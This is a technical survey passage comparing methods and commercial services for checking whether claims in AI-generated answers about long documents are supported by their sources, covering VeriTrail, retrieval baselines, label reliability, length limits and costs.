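The models in these two studies all have newer successors, so the scores are out of date, but later work still uses the datasets. *CLIPPER* (2025) trains models on synthetic claims about books and tests them on NoCha, and *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) uses NoCha to test a retrieval method. A later experiment that compares the main approaches directly uses the books from FABLES.

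### Tracing a claim back through the summaries

Some assistants write answers about long documents in stages, each of which can introduce errors. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each chunk of the document, then summarises groups of summaries until one text remains. GraphRAG, a method for large collections, extracts people, organisations and relationships from the text, writes reports on groups of them, and builds its answer from those reports.

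Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a checker from Microsoft Research that follows these stages backwards:

1. Claimify, their earlier extractor, splits the final answer into claims.
2. Software collects the texts from which the model wrote that answer and numbers their sentences.
3. A language model lists the sentences that strongly suggest that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It returns their numbers and a summary of what they contain. Software discards any number that doesn't exist, so the list can't include invented sentences.
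4. Using that summary, or the full chunk if the sentences come from the source itself, a language model labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If step 3 found nothing, the label is "not fully supported".
5. Software moves one stage back towards the source. If the claim failed, it follows every text it has just checked, in case step 3 overlooked something. Otherwise it follows only the texts that supplied evidence.
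6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the evidence comes from the source itself, no texts remain to check, or the claim has failed *q* times in a row.

With *q* = 1, the search ends at the first failure, even if that happens among the summaries. With *q* = 3, the checker always reaches a book's source text, because the summaries in the experiment had few enough layers.

The trail also shows a developer where an error probably arose. If a claim matches the summaries of summaries but not the texts behind them, the model most likely introduced the error when it wrote those summaries. For the books, 47% of the errors that VeriTrail traced arose in this middle layer.

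### The main approaches on the same claims

Metropolitansky and Larson built two test sets. For the first, they regenerated summaries of 22 FABLES books that average 118,000 tokens and extracted 734 claims from the summaries. Fourteen percent of these claims were not fully supported. For the second, they used GraphRAG to answer 20 questions from 1,479 news articles totalling 1.19 million tokens. The answers contained 560 claims, and 26% were not fully supported.

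The comparison covered VeriTrail and six alternatives. AlignScore and MiniCheck scored each claim against chunks of the source, and InFusE added sentences until its verdict stopped improving. In the retrieval method, GPT-4o judged the 15 chunks most similar to the claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini read the source directly. The table leaves out the few claims that at least one method labelled inconclusive.

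| Method | Balanced accuracy, books | News | Unsupported caught, books | News | Supported passed, books | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 89.8% | 82.8% | 76.2% |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 70.8% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Retrieval | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.8% | 57.5% | 83.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniCheck | 69.0% | 69.4% | 60.4% | 43.3% | 77.7% | 95.4% |
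| AlignScore | 67.5% | 62.7% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.8% | 57.6% | 31.2% | 70.1% | 90.3% | 45.1% |
| InFusE | 59.5% | 50.1% | 82.3% | 100% | 36.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.2% | 61.5% | 17.7% | 29.1% | 98.7% | 93.8% |

GPT-4.1 Mini read each book and marked almost every claim as supported, catching only 17.7% of the unsupported ones. Because most claims are supported, its plain accuracy would still be about 88%, higher than the 83% for VeriTrail with *q* = 1.

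Gemini 1.5 Pro was also lenient on the books, but on the news collection it flagged more than half of the supported claims as unsupported. This is likely because it often failed to find the relevant article among 1,479. A claim about a novel may seem to fit the story even when the model can't find the exact scene. A judge that can't find the evidence may therefore accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones, depending on the material.

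The news collection was too long for GPT-4.1 Mini, so the model received a random selection of about 80% of the articles for each claim. If the evidence for each claim were in only one article, about a fifth of the supported claims would have lost their evidence, but the model still passed 94% of them. Each news story had nine or ten articles, so the same fact may often have appeared in more than one. The model may also have passed claims without finding any evidence, which would fit its poor record on unsupported claims.

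AlignScore did best with a threshold of 0.6 on the books, which split into about 340 chunks each, and 0.9 on the news, which splits into several thousand. This fits the earlier calculation that the maximum rule needs a stricter threshold as the number of chunks grows. But AlignScore flagged 26% of the supported claims about books, although the same calculation predicts few false alarms on long sources. Many of these claims probably draw on more than one 350-token chunk. MiniCheck, with chunks of about 32,000 tokens, still flagged 22%, so larger chunks alone didn't solve the problem.

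InFusE's perfect recall on the news is worthless, because it flagged practically every claim.

Retrieval was the best of the alternatives here, whereas in FABLES and NoCha it did worse than reading the whole book with the same model. This may be because retrieval covered more of the book and used a different judge. Its fifteen chunks of up to 2,048 tokens cover about a quarter of an average book, compared with about 1% in FABLES. GPT-4o judged the retrieved text, while an older model and a small one read the whole source. The experiment therefore doesn't show that retrieval beats whole-document reading when the judges are equally strong. The methods might rank differently with current models, and the low scores for whole-book reading are the most likely to be out of date.

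The VeriTrail paper reports a review of sampled errors. In one, the checker accepted a claim that a character was eager to reunite with "her husband", although the text showed only that she was eager to see him, not that they were married. In another, it rejected a correct claim about Nike's North American sales because step 3 had selected the sentence about the decline but not the heading that named the region.

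### Where VeriTrail's lead comes from

For four of the alternatives, Metropolitansky and Larson reported the settings that scored best on the test data itself. This makes those methods look better than they would on new documents, so it can't explain VeriTrail's lead over them. But setting *q* to 3 shrinks VeriTrail's lead over retrieval on the news from nine points to about two.

There are also few unsupported claims, about 96 for the books based on the published percentages. If claims are independent, the eight-point lead over retrieval on the books could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

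The researchers tested their own method and also supplied many of the labels. For the books, they carried over existing "faithful" labels for 48% of the claims and labelled the rest themselves. They told the news annotators to count a claim as supported if the articles state or strongly imply it, and gave the language-model checkers much the same rule in their prompts. AlignScore, MiniCheck and InFusE had no such instructions, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

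VeriTrail also used the intermediate summaries, which the other methods didn't. Someone checking an answer about a contract usually doesn't have summaries like these. To measure what the summaries contributed, the researchers built a hybrid that traces claims through them but finds evidence by embedding search. They tested it on 6 of the books and 7 of the news questions. The table shows balanced accuracy with 15 retrieved texts.

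| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail (tracing, language model selects evidence) | 80.5% | 85.8% |
| Hybrid (tracing, embedding search) | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary retrieval (no tracing, embedding search) | 72.7% | 70.2% |

On the news, tracing accounts for most of the gain. On the books, letting a language model select the evidence adds about five points and tracing adds less than three, a difference of fewer than two unsupported claims. Metropolitansky and Larson rely here on macro F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores. By that measure, the hybrid did worse than ordinary retrieval on the books (61.5% against 66.6%). They credit the gain on the books mainly to evidence selection.

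This is encouraging for contracts, because a language model can select sentences from any document, with or without summaries. But the experiment didn't test a language model selecting evidence directly from the source, which is what a developer working with contracts would need.

The wording of the verdict prompt mattered even more. VeriTrail's prompt makes the model restate the claim, quote the relevant sentences and weigh conflicting evidence before it decides. Replacing it with a short true-or-false prompt from FABLES lowered VeriTrail's balanced accuracy from 79.0% to 70.4% on the books and from 85.6% to 68.2% on the news. Retrieval with five chunks also became less accurate, except with GPT-4.1 Mini on the books, where it improved slightly. All the language-model methods in the main comparison used the detailed prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain VeriTrail's lead. These drops suggest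 that developers should try a better prompt before building a more complicated system.

The gain over retrieval was expensive, as these costs per claim show.

| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, GPT-4o, *q* = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, GPT-4o, *q* = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| VeriTrail, Gemini 2.5 Flash, *q* = 1 | $0.09 | $0.14 |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o, 15 chunks | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, source read directly | $0.06 | $0.54 |
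| Gemini 1.5 Pro, source read directly | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| Human annotation | $1.65 | $2.41 |

With GPT-4o, VeriTrail cost about 8 times as much as retrieval on the books and 30 times as much on the news. Using a cheaper model removed most of the difference, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that VeriTrail still beat the alternatives with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tracing lets the checker skip most of a large collection. With *q* = 1, it examined 38% of the texts (summaries and source chunks) for a book claim, but only 0.3% for a news claim.

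### How often readers disagree

Human labels contain mistakes, which limit how well any checker can score. For two of the FABLES books, a second reader labelled 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91.3%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most claims are faithful, so two readers would often agree by chance.

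That disagreement, 8.7% of claims, is nearly as common as unfaithful claims in the checker test. If each reader mislabeled 4.5% of claims at random, they would disagree about this often. Given 1,000 claims, 100 of them truly unfaithful, such a reader would label about 136 unfaithful, 96 correctly and 40 by mistake. A perfect checker would flag only 70% of those 136, and its balanced accuracy against the reader's labels would be about 85%.

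This ceiling is only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't random and some of the disagreements may have been between "unfaithful" and "partly supported". The VeriTrail labels for the same books went through a further round of checking. Still, when unsupported claims are rare, differences between checkers that score in the eighties may partly reflect errors in the labels.

This problem affects NoCha less because half of its claims are false. If the same 4.5% of its labels were wrong, a perfect checker would score 95.5%. Its labels also seem more reliable, probably because the writers made each claim clearly true or false. New readers who checked 152 of the claims agreed with 148 of the labels.

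Agreement was lower on VeriTrail's news claims. Five people labelled them, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two annotators, was 0.49. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims that nobody reported being unsure about, and 0.38 for the rest. The final label was the majority label for 81% of the claims, and one of the researchers chose it for the others.

Length may not be the main reason for this disagreement. Metropolitansky and Larson compare their figures with those for AmbiFC, a dataset whose passages have at most 20 sentences. Alpha on AmbiFC was 0.55 for the claims with high certainty and 0.21 for the rest, both lower than on the news articles.

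Some claims have no clearly correct label. VeriTrail accepted a claim that Nvidia works with other "tech giants" because the articles named Alphabet and Oracle as partners. Its creators counted this as an error, since no article called those companies tech giants. Checkers and annotators limited to two labels have to force such claims into one of them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds a separate label for claims that can be verified only with outside knowledge. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) adds labels for subjective and ambiguous claims to a set of story summaries.

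### Labels for whole summaries

Many older benchmarks label each summary as a whole rather than each claim. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply the strict rule to these summaries or accept ones that are mostly right.

Five open models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and the human labels were then compared with the lowest and the average sentence score for each summary. If annotators follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary ungrounded, their labels should track the lowest score more closely. But the labels tracked the average more closely for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

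The models' own mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because one wrong verdict changes the minimum more than the average. So the researchers also looked at summaries that annotators had accepted even though all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the accepted summaries, depending on the benchmark. In a sample, a reviewer confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful.

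Lenient human labels can make a lenient checker look better than a strict one. In the *SummaC* tests, averaging over the sentences of a summary beat the strict rule by about three points, and lenient labels may explain part of that gap. Labelling each claim reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou found the same tendency when they repeated the analysis within sentences, using smaller sub-claims.

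Two other sets cover longer sources, but both are small. Zhong and Litman list 90 summaries in LongSciVerify, which Bishop and colleagues labelled by showing annotators retrieved snippets. Its sources average 3,777 words for medical papers and 6,236 for papers from other sciences. LongEval has 40 summaries of medical papers averaging 3,158 words. The longest of these averages is about a sixteenth of the length of a NoCha novel.

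Each Kendall's tau on LongEval is based on only 40 summaries and has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the gap between MiniCheck (0.58) and GPT-4o (0.51) is too small to show which checker is better.

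## What deployed systems do and what they cost

Developers can buy a grounding check instead of building one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell one as an online service. Vectara offers its HHEM models through a paid service and has released one version for free download. The table shows how much text each accepts. English averages about four characters per token, so 100,000 characters are about 25,000 tokens.

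| Check | Longest source | Longest answer | If the source is longer | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 100,000 characters | 5,000 characters | not documented | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | 55,000 characters | 7,500 characters | error message | June 2024 (source), May 2026 (answer) |
| Google | 200 passages of 10,000 characters | 4,096 words | not documented | July 2026 |
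| Vectara HHEM-2.3 | no limit | not documented | does not arise | undated |

The 20,000-token example contract has about 80,000 characters. Bedrock accepts it whole and Google accepts it as eight passages, but it exceeds Microsoft's 2024 limit. A 118,000-token novel is nearly five times Bedrock's limit but would fill only 48 of Google's 200 passages. Bedrock also limits the length of the answer, and a 1,200-word summary, at about 7,000 characters, is too long.

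### What happens beyond the limit

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* doesn't specify whether Bedrock rejects or truncates a source that exceeds the length limit. Bedrock combines multiple source texts in a request, so splitting a document within one request probably doesn't avoid the limit. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* says the result of a check includes a score, the threshold and the action taken. None of these would show a developer that Bedrock had checked only part of the source.

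Google leaves developers to split long documents themselves. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* recommends supplying smaller passages, labelled with details such as a title or author, instead of one very large passage. The service treats each sentence of the answer as one claim and returns a score that is roughly the fraction of claims the passages support. In one example, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but adds that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no credit because it is only partly right, and the answer scores 0.54.

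The service responds in under half a second, fast enough to check every reply from a chatbot. But Google Cloud doesn't say whether the service compares a claim with several passages together. If it compares the claim with one passage at a time, it could miss exceptions, as other checkers that work chunk by chunk can.

Microsoft's current limit for sources is unclear. Its *Groundedness detection* page states only that the maximum length varies by mode. The Chinese quickstart guide, *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, limits the answer to 7,500 characters but gives no figure for the source. The table's figure of 55,000 characters comes from a June 2024 version of *Groundedness detection*, which also stated that longer input causes an error. An error is inconvenient, but the developer at least knows that no check took place.

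The service has not always behaved as documented. In March 2025, a developer reported that it flagged an ungrounded answer of 750 characters but returned "false", meaning it found nothing ungrounded, at 751 (J C, 2025, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*). It also wrongly approved longer answers of up to 7,500 characters, above which it returned an error message. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug ten days later but gave no date for a fix.

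A developer can look for such faults with two tests. In the first, the developer puts an obvious error at the end of a long answer, and the check should flag the error. In the second, the developer puts the only support for a claim at the end of a long source, and the check should pass the claim. These tests are worth running on any of the services, because the AWS, Microsoft and Google pages give no accuracy figures for any length.

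### Vectara's unlimited input

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes how the company removed the length limit from its HHEM models. The first model, from 2023, accepted at most 512 tokens, and HHEM-2.0, from April 2024, accepted sequences of any length. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares two later versions, the free HHEM-2.1-Open and the commercial HHEM-2.3. Both accept text of any length, but the open version is based on T5, a Google model trained mostly on short inputs.

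The comparison includes balanced accuracy on summaries of interviews and meetings, divided into those with sources below and above 4,608 characters.

| Summaries | HHEM-2.1-Open, shorter | Longer | HHEM-2.3, shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 71.6% | 62.6% | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Meetings | 63.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 86.0% |

On the interviews, the open model caught 53% of the hallucinated summaries with shorter sources and 33% of those with longer ones. Its balanced accuracy implies that it passed just over 90% of the supported summaries in both groups, so its accuracy fell entirely because it missed more hallucinations. On the meetings, both models did better with longer sources, presumably because the two groups also differed in ways other than length.

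The dividing line of 4,608 characters is only about 1,150 tokens. HHEM-2.3's steady results therefore show that it works on sources somewhat longer than a news article, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on contracts or books.

This matters for Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising an article. The leaderboard used HHEM-2.3 as its judge when Vectara published the comparison. For a newer version, Vectara expanded the test set from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, which is nearly 28 times the dividing line in the comparison. If the judge misses more errors in summaries of long articles, every model's hallucination rate will look too low. The ranking could still be right, provided the judge misses errors at the same rate for every model.

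Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard used documents of up to 32,000 tokens when it launched in December 2024. Three large language models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judged the answers, and the leaderboard averaged their scores. Using models from several companies reduces the bias from judges favouring answers by related models, but all three may still miss the same relevant clause in a long document.

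### A cheap model first, an expensive one for the rest

Deep research agents plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a report. One session can retrieve hundreds of documents, far more than most checkers can read at once. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such reports that uses a cascade, in which a cheap model settles the easy claims and passes the rest to an expensive one.

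1. A language model splits the report into claims and keeps the citations attached to each.
2. Software cuts the cited documents into chunks of 15 sentences.
3. An embedding search discards chunks with a similarity to the claim below 0.4, and a reranker picks the best five from the rest.
4. An entailment model compares the claim with these chunks. If it finds support with a confidence above 0.99, the claim passes.
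5. A language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judges every other claim.
6. If a claim with a citation fails, the checker repeats the search over everything the agent retrieved. Support found there makes the claim "misattributed". Otherwise it is "fabricated".

The entailment model can make the final decision only when it labels a claim as supported. Claims it labels as contradicted always go to the language model, whatever the confidence score. The language model therefore rechecks claims wrongly labeled as contradicted, but not unsupported claims that the entailment model has accepted.

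Zhan and colleagues tested the cascade on claims from FEVER and from SciFact-Open, a dataset of scientific claims.

| | FEVER (659 claims) | SciFact-Open (279 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the entailment model | 261 | 111 |
| Accuracy on those claims | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Cascade, all claims | 94.0% | 86.2% |
| Language model alone, all claims | 93.3% | 85.9% |

The cascade avoided about 40% of the calls to the language model with no loss of accuracy. Its apparent lead in accuracy amounts to four or five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, which could easily be chance. The confidence threshold needs to be very strict, because the entailment model's accuracy fell to 86% on FEVER and 71% on SciFact-Open when its confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99.

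The entailment model settled 111 scientific claims and got 11 wrong. Since it can only pass claims, all 11 should be unsupported claims that it passed, and the language model never checked them. Its error rate on FEVER was much lower, at 4 of 261, but its name lists FEVER among its training datasets, so the scientific result is probably the better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar documents.

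In a larger test, the full procedure was 95.2% accurate on FEVER and 87.3% on SciFact-Open. Zhan and colleagues also used FEVER to choose the similarity cutoff and chunk length, so the FEVER figure is somewhat favourable. Raising the cutoff from the chosen 0.4 to 0.7 lowered accuracy on FEVER to 80.3%, presumably because it discarded much of the evidence.

They also compared the checker with two human annotators, who reviewed about 8,800 claims, actions and other units from 20 research sessions. The annotators' agreement before discussion was high (kappa 0.83). In the first round, they found problems in 71% of the units. The researchers revised the checker's prompts and repeated the review twice, after which about 4% had problems, all minor. This shows that the prompts improved, but it isn't an independent test, because the annotators' findings guided the revisions and every round used the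 same 20 sessions.

The prompt also tells the language model to accept ambiguous claims, which makes missed errors more likely. Even so, the checker labelled 22% to 32% of claims from six research agents as fabricated or misattributed. The researchers chose or altered the 100 tasks to provoke hallucinations, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary reports.

### Claims without a citation

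The cascade checks a cited claim against the documents it cites, so it doesn't have to search everything. But reports don't repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 50 report-writing tasks, traces uncited claims back to earlier citations.

A language model first sorts the claims into six types. Types A to C have a source, given either in the sentence itself or somewhere earlier in the report, and the checker verifies these. Types D to F include structural remarks, the report's own conclusions and claims with no recoverable source. For each sentence *s* with a source, the language model then identifies the earlier sentences *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on that *s* depends on. The checker compares the claim with all their citations:

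documents to check = *C*(*s*) ∪ *C*(*r*₁) ∪ *C*(*r*₂) ∪ …

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of documents that sentence *s* cites. In one example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new type of solar cell. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes the improvement to layers of different materials. It inherits the previous sentence's source because it continues the same point.

Han and colleagues validated the tracing step against expert-marked links between sentences. They argue that a wrong link does little harm, because the claim still passes only if the inherited document supports it. That holds if the verifier is reliable, but each extra document gives an imperfect verifier another chance to find support that isn't there. A missed link can also cause a false alarm.

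Type F is a larger gap. The same example report claims that the new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, with no source anywhere. The checker classes this claim as unsourced and doesn't verify it, but a grounding checker for ordinary answers should flag it. Zhan and colleagues' checker does look for a source by comparing uncited claims with everything the agent retrieved.

Both designs rely on the report's writer to point to the evidence. If an agent cites a document that supports a claim and ignores another that contradicts it, the claim still passes.

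### The cost of checking 100 claims

Suppose a developer wants to check 100 claims about a 118,000-token book. Submitting the whole book with each claim takes 11.8 million input tokens, while submitting only 5,000 retrieved tokens with each claim takes 0.5 million.

Turbo360's guide to managing Azure costs lists Microsoft's groundedness check at $0.38 per 1,000 records of up to 1,000 characters each. If Microsoft charges for source text as well, that is about $1.52 per million tokens. Microsoft's service wouldn't accept the whole book, so the table applies the same rate to a language model that does. Model prices vary widely, but the ratios between the rows don't depend on the price.

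If every prompt begins with the book, the provider can cache the book and charge less for reusing it. In the table, we assume that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Method | Equivalent full-price tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book, one claim per prompt | 11.8 million | $17.94 |
| Same, with the book cached | 1.29 million | $1.96 |
| Whole book, ten claims per prompt | 1.18 million | $1.79 |
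| Same, with the book cached | 0.22 million | $0.34 |
| Whole book, all claims in one prompt | 0.12 million | $0.18 |
| 5,000 retrieved tokens per claim | 0.5 million | $0.76 |

For a book of *L* tokens, *m* prompts and cached tokens at a fraction *d* of the normal price, the equivalent number of full-price tokens is:

*L* × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *d*)

Caching alone cuts the cost of whole-book checking to about a ninth, but that is still more than twice the cost of retrieval. If each prompt contains 25 claims, the model reads the book only four times. This takes 472,000 tokens even without caching, slightly fewer than retrieval takes.

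Retrieval is less useful for shorter documents. Checking 20 claims together against the whole example contract takes about 20,000 tokens, while retrieving 5,000 tokens for each claim takes 100,000, so retrieval may cost five times as much.

The cascade is also cheap. Five chunks of 15 sentences are roughly 1,900 tokens, so checking 100 claims takes about 190,000 tokens. If the entailment model settled 40% of the claims, as it did in the tests, the language model would need about 110,000 tokens, which would cost $0.17, close to the cost of reading the book once. VeriTrail, at $0.90 per book claim with GPT-4o, would cost $90 for the same 100 claims. An encoder on the developer's own hardware has no price per token, and the 32,000-token encoder reads 24,000 tokens in a sixteenth of a second.

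These figures exclude the text the model writes, which usually costs several times as much per token as the text it reads. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each claim and output costs five times as much as input, 100 verdicts add $0.38. That is little compared with the cost of reading the book 100 times, but it is twice the cost of reading it once. So when a developer has the model judge the claims together, the length of the reasoning affects the bill more than the length of the book.
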